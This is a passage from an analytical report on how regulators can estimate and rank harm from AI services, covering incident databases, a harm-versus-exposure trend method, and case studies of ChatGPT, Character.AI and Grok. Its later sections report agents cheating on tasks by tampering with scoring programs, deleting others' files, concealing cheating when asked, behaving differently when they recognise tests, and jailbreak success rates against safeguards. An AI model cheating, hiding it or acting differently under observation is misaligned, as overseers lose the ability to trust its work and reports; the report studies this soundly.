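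Even the number of entries is unreliable, because one event can produce several. The OECD monitor groups articles within a window of four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may appear as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Slow harms, however, are undercounted. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

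The databases are better evidence about the kinds of harm that occur. In the current version of the tracker, MIT classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. The largest category is malicious use, most of it fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common type of system makes deepfake videos. Those findings could help a regulator choose which harms to study, but they give little basis for choosing among operators.

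### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed a method for learning more from this poor data. It compares two periods and estimates whether a harm is becoming more common because people are using AI more or because each use is becoming more dangerous.

The analyst begins by writing a monitoring question that specifies four things: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For example, the analyst might ask, "Among American teenagers who discuss self-harm with a companion app, how many receive encouragement to hurt themselves per year?" The question "Are chatbots dangerous for teenagers?" is too vague because two analysts could count different events among different teenagers. If a search of the databases finds few incidents that fit all four parts but many that fit only some, the question is probably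 too narrow.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, and gives each estimate a tier according to the evidence behind it:

- Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that American law requires for self-driving cars.
- Tier 2 combines proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for the missing one.
- Tier 3 is a range supplied by experts.
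- Tier 4 is a decision not to estimate, for cases where the experts can't agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

Incident databases play a limited role in finding where harm is concentrated. They give a minimum number of harmful events, but even a precise count would be of little use if exposure were only a guess, because the answer is only as reliable as its weakest estimate.

The last step is to compare the trends. The change in the harm rate is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure:

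change in harm rate = (H₂ ÷ H₁) ÷ (E₂ ÷ E₁)

H is the number of harmful events, E is exposure, and the small numbers mark the first and second periods. The result falls into one of four trajectories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: keep watching in case the safeguards fail | Escalating: investigate urgently |
| Exposure falling | Receding: carry on as before | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

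If the analyst cannot tell which way one of the trends is going, they label the trajectory "unclassifiable". The labels also don't show how much harm there is. Mengesha and colleagues note that a large "concentrating" harm may deserve attention before a small "escalating" one, so a regulator needs to see the estimates as well as the label.

### The self-harm estimate step by step

The researchers' main example is their estimate of how often chatbots failed American users who sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 2025. No source counts these conversations, so they built a tier 2 estimate from a chain of proxies. They start with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. They divide these figures by OpenAI's share of web traffic to chatbots to estimate the users of all chatbots,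 then take 18% of that to estimate the users in the United States. The estimated number of weekly American users rises from about 34 million to about 243 million over the period.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to every chatbot and every week, then added up the months to get about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

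The failure estimates are based on OpenAI's test results for successive models, with 60% of replies assumed to be unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The trajectory is classed as "mitigating" because conversations grew faster than failures.

Annual totals hide what happened within 2025. This table applies the same assumptions to three separate months, with the July user count interpolated:

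| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American weekly users, all chatbots | 34 million | 165 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations in the month | 220,000 | 1,070,000 | 1,580,000 |
| Unsatisfactory replies | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Failures in the month | 130,000 | 640,000 | 130,000 |

These figures show failures increasing fivefold and then returning to their starting level, while the comparison of whole years shows only a rise. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier labels a spike and reversal as steady change. Someone setting priorities for January 2026 would have wanted the monthly figures.

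The result depends on several assumptions:

- Users of other chatbots raise the subject of suicide as often as ChatGPT's users do, and get equally good replies.
- The 0.15% that OpenAI measured in 2025 also held throughout 2024.
- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week.
- Web traffic is a fair guide to the number of users, and use grew in a straight line between the known dates.
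- OpenAI's test results describe ordinary conversations.

The last of these is hard to accept. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The real failure rate in 2024 could have been far below 60%. If it was 6%, and the later rates were also ten times too high, failures would have risen from 240,000 to 400,000. They would still have grown by the same proportion, because the error affects both years equally. OpenAI's estimate that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% separately supports the direction of the trend in failure rates.

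The assumption that OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot matters more for setting priorities. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, and as of May 2026 Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini. If the other chatbots had not improved at all and still gave unsatisfactory replies 60% of the time in December 2025, total failures that month would have been about 455,000 instead of 130,000, with more than four-fifths of them outside ChatGPT. The harm rate for the year would still have fallen, to about 44%, so the label "mitigating" would still be right for the market as a whole. But the estimate treats all chatbots as equally safe, so it can't help a regulator decide which of them to examine.

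To simulate the uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, then drew thousands of random combinations. Their published probability of 58.6% for "mitigating" includes a penalty that moves probability to "unclassifiable" when the combinations show trends in different directions. Without the penalty, the same inputs give about 82% for "mitigating" and 14% for "escalating". The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated harm from exposure. A mistake in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the harm rate, so the rate depends on the test results that OpenAI warned about.

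### A low rate across a very large user base

ChatGPT is the clearest case of harm that could be large because usage is large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* converted these percentages into about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users at the time. At the 1.2 billion users OpenAI reported in September 2026, the same percentages would mean 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week. One of OpenAI's later safety updates, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives test results but no new percentages.

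Many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some may have got help. The percentages measure exposure. Estimating harm would also require the share of real conversations that went badly, but OpenAI has published only how much that share fell, not the share itself.

The incident databases include few cases of self-harm or death. Li and colleagues coded just one of their 499 incidents as self-harm and five as loss of life. Some deaths have led to lawsuits, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

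Ranking services by usage would correctly put ChatGPT first, but it would not help anyone find the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in every million. A filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the rest would flag about 2,450 messages per million, and fewer than one in five of them would contain such signs. Human review doesn't settle every case either. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

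### A smaller service with vulnerable users

Character.AI was the largest service that let people talk to invented characters. It had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT had about 19 times as many users in a week as Character.AI had in a month. The two services would cause equal harm only if Character.AI users were at least 19 times as likely to come to harm as ChatGPT users.

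There are reasons to expect a higher rate of incidents from character apps. They are popular with teenagers, and their makers design them to be engaging by agreeing with users instead of challenging them. Most of the prominent suicides that people blame on chatbots involve teenagers. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental-health problems, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite.

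But nobody has published a harm rate for Character.AI. A settlement doesn't establish that the product caused a death. Lawsuits are also a selective record, like news stories, because the family has to find the conversations, connect them with what happened and afford a lawyer. The true factor could be 19, since a service can have both more users in distress and worse replies to them. It could also be three, and Character.AI could cause far less harm in total than ChatGPT.

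This uncertainty is a good reason to look more closely at Character.AI. If the company published the same figures as OpenAI, broken down by age, an analyst could easily narrow the range a great deal. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate monitoring questions for teenagers and for character platforms, because an average over all chatbots and all ages would hide this kind of problem. Weighting harms by severity could also change the ranking. If Character.AI's victims were all children and ChatGPT's all adults, a regulator that counts harm to a child as five times as serious would rank the two services equally when Character.AI's rate of harm was only about four times ChatGPT's.

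### One feature that produced harm in bulk

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owned the social network X in early 2026. People can use Grok through its own app and website, or by addressing its account on X, which replies publicly. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok. Users began asking it to undress women in photographs the women had posted, and it published the edited images in the same thread.

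Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026). *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (The Star, 2026) says the researcher Genevieve Oh watched the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The other top five sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. It is unclear whether 79 is the average for each site or the total for all five, so Grok produced either about 17 or about 85 times as many as the five combined.

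Three groups estimated the scale in different ways:

| Estimate | Period | What they counted | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in The Star | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 6,700 |
| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women (at least 1.8 million) | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Independent | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children (about 3 million) | About 11,400 |

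The last two rates are averages calculated from the totals. The Center's estimate is the highest partly because it uses the widest definition, which covers anyone in underwear or swimwear. Some of those images probably showed people who had asked for them. Still, three separate methods gave estimates within a factor of two of each other, which is much better evidence than exists for ChatGPT or Character.AI. Researchers could collect this evidence because Grok posted the images publicly.

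The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its random sample of 20,000. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images from the period, that is about 23,000, with a sampling error of roughly plus or minus a fifth. Some later accounts state the number more firmly. For example, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But the Center's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition of "sexualised" is broader than most legal definitions of abuse material.

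X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users in the second week of January, and about a week later said it would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions applied to Grok's account on X but not to its app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. A monitor that listed Grok as one product might have recorded the problem as fixed.

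Even on X, Grok was still making sexualised images of real people without their consent. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million of Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those, or 1,500 conversations, produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X might have removed some of those images for breaking its rules. Users often reached the sexualised images in small steps, asking for tighter clothes or a different pose. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets.

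The difference between 65% and 3% does not show that the rate fell, because the Center counted all sexualised images and Fontana and colleagues counted only those of real people who had not consented. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The 1,500 conversations are 3% of those with an image but only 0.07% of all conversations in the sample. An operator that tracked harm per conversation would have seen such a low rate that it missed a feature that was failing every day.

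Usage figures would not have singled out Grok, which had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025 (Vergnolle), well behind the leading chatbots. User counts also leave out the victims, most of whom had only posted a photograph. Complaints were no better as a signal. One woman told Bloomberg, in a story The Star carried, that she and her friends had reported the images to X and never got an answer. The early warning was a new feature followed by a fourteenfold jump in output, which anyone counting the account's posts could have seen within days.

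xAI seems to have had few people looking. Vergnolle cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. X had filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January, and the European Commission opened an investigation that was still unfinished in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

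### Harms that the method cannot place

Comparing harm with exposure does not work for fraud or cyberattacks, even though fraud dominates the incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues tried the comparison on both and could not classify either.

For cyberattacks, the researchers asked how many large financial companies suffered data breaches in attacks that used AI. Exposure here means all attempted attacks, including failed ones, and nobody records those. The harm data were contradictory. In a yearly survey by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall to noise, because Verizon's contributors change each year and most of the breached firms were of unknown size. No source recorded which attacks had used AI, so the researchers assumed that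 practically all had.

The figures for investment scams that use deepfakes are a little better. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Victims may not know that a face or voice was fake, and older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of people who lose money to mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer bureau. The AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries for 2025, from which the researchers used software to estimate anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims. Nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. The researchers suspected that exposure had grown faster than harm but thought the evidence wasn't good enough to conclude this.

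Harm from criminal misuse is hard to locate because criminals choose their targets and do not report their attempts. By contrast, a user who asks a chatbot about suicide leaves a record on the operator's servers, whether or not the reply is good. A scammer may write a script with one company's model, clone a voice with another's and advertise on a third company's platform, while the victim sees only the advertisement. Even a complete count of victims would not show how much each service contributed to the harm.

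Operators can see some of the misuse on their own services, but it appears in the data only if they look for it and publish what they find. Verizon's 2026 report drew on 793 accounts that Anthropic had confirmed as malicious. The typical account was used to seek help with about 15 different techniques, which is useful evidence about what attackers want from a model. But the report doesn't show that attackers prefer Anthropic's models to those of a company that has published nothing.

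The method also misses harms that build up without a distinct event (standing conditions), because there is nothing to count. For harms too diffuse or private for incident reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the operators. Until someone collects these, the analyst should mark the harm as unknown in the inventory at each endpoint where it could occur, rather than leave the cell blank. A spreadsheet will usually treat a blank cell as zero and so put the endpoint at the bottom of the list.

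## Choosing proxies for harm that has not been recorded

A new endpoint has no incident history, and a short record without incidents is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose an endpoint has handled 10,000 relevant conversations without a harmful event. Its true harm rate could still be about 30 per 100,000, because an endpoint with that rate would have a 5% chance of causing no harm in 10,000 conversations. (As a rule of thumb, after n conversations without harm, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n.) The new endpoint's rate could therefore be 15 times that of Endpoint A in the earlier example, which was 2 per 100,000, even if somebody would have noticed every harmful event.

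The worst harms may have no record anywhere, a problem insurers have faced before. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Without a record of harm, an analyst has to rely on proxies. The main candidates are training compute, dangerous-capability tests, tool access, field of use, the share of vulnerable users, past violations and complaints, and behavioural tests. Each gives evidence about only part of expected harm. For example, the age of an app's users affects the harm rate and the severity weight, but it is not evidence of how many conversations take place.

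### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running for a week to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

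Training compute should correlate with harm because models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. People are also likely to use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures could do more harm.

Compute also has practical advantages. It is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas the number of users is unknown until after release. Cloud companies can verify the figure without disclosing the developer's secrets. A developer that cuts compute to avoid attention will generally get a weaker model.

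Heim and Koessler nevertheless argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter. High compute use should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Some small models are much more dangerous than some large ones, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run make compute a less reliable proxy still. In 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, but such improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

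CSET is more sceptical. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and then checked the resulting categories against a random sample of 200. The study identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm:

- harm by design, when developers build a system to do harm
- misuse of a system built for something else
- attacks on AI systems
- AI failures, such as errors and bias
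- failures of human oversight
- integration harm, when deploying a system in a particular setting does unintended damage

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with model capabilities, because many incidents involve single-purpose systems. These include apps for making fake nudes, shopping sites accused of rigging their rankings to favour their own brands, and an image search that antisemitic groups manipulated by mislabelling photographs. A compute threshold for general-purpose models would not cover any of these systems.

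However, the evidence for a weak correlation consists of cases, and calculating a correlation would also require knowing how many systems are in use at each level of capability. Simple systems have been around for longer, so they could account for many incidents even if each one were fairly safe.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Heim and Koessler focus mainly on large-scale harm that has not happened yet and expect other laws to deal with some dangerous small models. An analyst can accept both arguments by treating high compute as a reason to test a model, without ever dropping an endpoint from monitoring because its model used little compute.

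Compute can't distinguish between endpoints that share a model, so the chat app, API, homework helper and cloud platform in the earlier example would all have the same score.

### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, covers five areas, including cyberattacks and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines.

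A model that can't write working attack code can't help much with a cyberattack, whatever its users want. A low score on a capability test is therefore good evidence of low risk, provided the testers tried hard enough to get a high one, but they may not know whether they did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

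A high score shows only that harm is possible, so estimating how much harm is likely requires assumptions about attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends stating which tools, skills and resources an attack requires and who might attempt it, from novices to well-organised hacking groups. A model that lets novices do expert work creates many more potential attackers than one that only saves experts a few hours.

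Even for confirmed attackers, skill is an uncertain guide to risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched a year of real attacks against a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The resulting patterns challenge the assumption that sophistication or range of techniques is a good measure of risk. There is also no settled way to estimate expected harm from capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading approaches with the help of a workshop of 22 experts, and produced an agenda of open questions.

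Safeguards can differ between endpoints even when the capability is the same, so the analyst should also look for tests of safeguards. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tests include attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Single attempts got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 44% chance with Neon. The real probabilities could be higher, since *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. They could be much lower if the operator suspends accounts after two or three attempts.

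Developers run capability tests before release. Government institutes and outside companies can also run them, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model without its safeguards. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the safeguards, including people who might misuse it.

### Tool access and autonomy

An agent, a model with tools for acting on other software, can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) argues that the model determines how an agent tends to behave, while the tools determine whether that tendency can become a harmful action. Agents in ordinary use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do because somebody had given them tools for irreversible actions.

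Stein collected public tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that packages one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, servers with no stars, and entries without clearly described tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

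A language model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choices 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from download counts on npm and PyPI, two sites that distribute software packages. These counts were available for 3,854 servers.

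| | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose tools of any kind | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Most of the tools only read data, but tools that can act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because developers adopted general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while business, finance and customer service account for 18% and 5%.

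Like downloads of open models, these figures count installations rather than uses. Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. About four-fifths of the servers had no download data, and the counts leave out ready-made connectors in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The share for IT tools was 80% in usage counts from Smithery, compared with 90% in the download data. Errors of that size are too small to explain the growth of action tools, but the figures may describe what developers are trying out better than what businesses rely on.

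An inventory would only need to record whether each endpoint can only read, can act within one system, or can act almost anywhere. The analyst also needs to know how often a person has to approve the agent's actions. Stein treats this separately, as autonomy, because it depends on how the agent is configured. A coding agent that requests approval before every deletion is safer than an identical one whose user has turned off those requests.

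Even an accurate list of tools can understate what an agent will do. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. General-purpose tools pose a different problem because their names don't show what an agent will use them for. A browser, for example, can fetch a recipe or malware.

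The operator knows which tools it has connected, and a company that hosts the model can often see the agent's requests to use them. Outsiders have to rely on product documentation and public registries.

### Field of use

The field of use is the kind of work or decision that an endpoint supports, such as homework, tax returns or parole. It mainly suggests how severe harm could be, because the same error rate matters more in prescribing drugs than in recommending films. It also suggests where integration harm and failures of human oversight may occur, which can happen even when the model works as its developer intended. For instance, a hospital might give nurses so many accurate warnings that they stop reading them.

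Stein estimated the stakes of agent tools by matching them to occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. One of its surveys asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or money. Most action tools supported occupations with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Finance was an exception, with far more action tools than other high-stakes work. The number of MCP servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A financial regulator could have used that growth as an early warning, without waiting for losses.

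An occupation is a coarse measure of stakes, though. The medical tools in the study processed images but did not authorise prescriptions. People also find it hard to agree on which field a tool belongs to. Agreement between the human checkers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

General chat apps are even harder to classify because people use them for all kinds of tasks. Data from one kind of endpoint can't substitute for data from another. In the figures Stein compares, computing and mathematical work makes up 92% of agent-tool downloads but only about 36% of use on ChatGPT and Claude's chat app. The inventory should give a general app a mixture of fields, including the sensitive ones, instead of labelling it "general" and assigning an average severity.

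Operators can state the field their product is meant for, and anyone can read their marketing. But only a company that can see the content of conversations can check whether people use the product in that field.

### Share of minors and other vulnerable users

Two apps can give identical replies and do different amounts of harm because their users differ. If vulnerable users account for a share s of relevant conversations, and each of their conversations is k times as likely to end in harm, then:

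average harm rate = harm rate for other users × (1 + s × (k − 1))

Suppose the harm rate for minors is 5 times the rate for adults (k = 5). An app where minors have 10% of the relevant conversations would then have an average harm rate 1.4 times the adult rate. If they had 60% of those conversations, the average would be 3.4 times the adult rate.

The value of k is the weak point in this calculation. The lawsuits over Character.AI are consistent with a high value but can't be used to estimate it. If k is 2, the two apps differ by a factor of about 1.5, and if k is 10, by a factor of about 3.4. Both factors are below 10, so an app with mostly teenage users and a tenth of the exposure would cause less expected harm in either case, unless its replies were also worse or the severity weights differed.

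Children may lie about their age, so an app that bans them may report that it has none. Adults in a mental-health crisis don't report it when they sign up. An operator could infer who is vulnerable from users' conversations, but this would create a database of their most private problems.

The share of users who are minors can also be a poor guide to their number. If 2% of a chat app's 100 million users are minors, it serves 2 million minors, four times as many as a companion app with a million users, half of them minors. The age of users is irrelevant when the victims are other people, such as the children in the images that Grok edited.

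Operators whose users hold accounts have the best information, especially those that sell to schools. Outsiders can check an app's age rating or survey teenagers about what they use.

### Past violations and complaints

A new endpoint has no track record, but its operator may have one. That record can include past violations, which a court, regulator or auditor has established, and complaints, which are allegations by users. Both may predict harm on a new product because the operator often uses the same managers and procedures for it. X left Grok out of three annual risk reports before the image scandal, and that omission would have been a fair reason to look closely at Grok's next feature.

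Complaints also provide early evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has tested for. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, sorted by a language model. About 17% describe destructive actions, such as deleting files. The site rates 40.7% of the reports as involving no real damage and 3.4% as severe harm.

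Nobody has verified these reports, and they come from sites used mainly by programmers. The collection could help someone who monitors coding agents, but it would make a companion app look safer than it is, because the app's users are unlikely to post on sites like GitHub.

As with the public databases, counting known incidents can penalise companies for being open. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluation group METR, contains 24 incidents from public sources, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of the incidents, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. Ranking companies by these entries would put Anthropic first because it has published the most. Counts of violations are similarly biased towards countries with active regulators and companies large enough to attract the regulators' attention.

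Complaints are most useful for tracking one operator over time. If the number per thousand users doubles after an update, and the complaint form hasn't changed, something has probably gone wrong. Operators and retailers hold most of the complaints, while court judgments and fines are usually public. A startup will have no record of either, so its level of harm should count as unknown.

### Behavioural safety tests

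A capability test measures what a model can do, whereas a behavioural test measures what it tends to do. In a behavioural test, Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scored their work. It scored each model by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

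| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences are less meaningful, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The results are a good reason to record the exact model in the inventory rather than just the developer, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

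A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model is safe in other ways. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in that test. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has some interest in keeping those developers as customers.

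Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked, most did not report having cheated. These results support the view that cheating is widespread, but they can't confirm Gray Swan's ranking because the tasks were different.

### What it takes to carry a test rate over to real use

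Suppose an endpoint runs a million agent tasks a month on a model with a cheating rate of 8%. It would be wrong to predict 80,000 harmful events, because many real tasks offer no opportunity to cheat and many cheats do no damage. A better estimate is:

harmful cheats = tasks × share with an opportunity to cheat × cheating rate × share of cheats that do harm

If 5% of tasks offer an opportunity to cheat and 1% of cheats do harm, there would be 40 harmful cheats a month. A model with a cheating rate of 0.8% would produce four. But the 5% and the 1% are guesses. If the model with the lower rate were deployed at a bank where 10% of cheats did harm, it would also produce 40 a month.

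The 8% figure itself applies to real tasks only under further assumptions: the opportunities to cheat must be as tempting as those in the test, the agent's surroundings must not change its behaviour, the method of detecting cheating must be accurate, and the model must behave the same way when it recognises a test as when it doesn't.

A rate of cheating measured on agents working alone could be far too low for an endpoint that runs them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

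Cheating is hard to detect on both sides of the comparison. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language models can both be unreliable judges of cheating. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent has used one. That works in a test, but nobody can plant every loophole in a customer's own software.

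Models are also good at recognising tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test.

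Developers can look for this problem by counting how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares those counts in safety tests and in real traffic, but notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would help, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that some suspicion may be unavoidable in tests of high-stakes tasks, because models probably don't do such tasks in real life yet.

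Williams and colleagues also tested directly how accurate such predictions are. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

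The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the kinds of prohibited content that could be compared. Predictions from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software.

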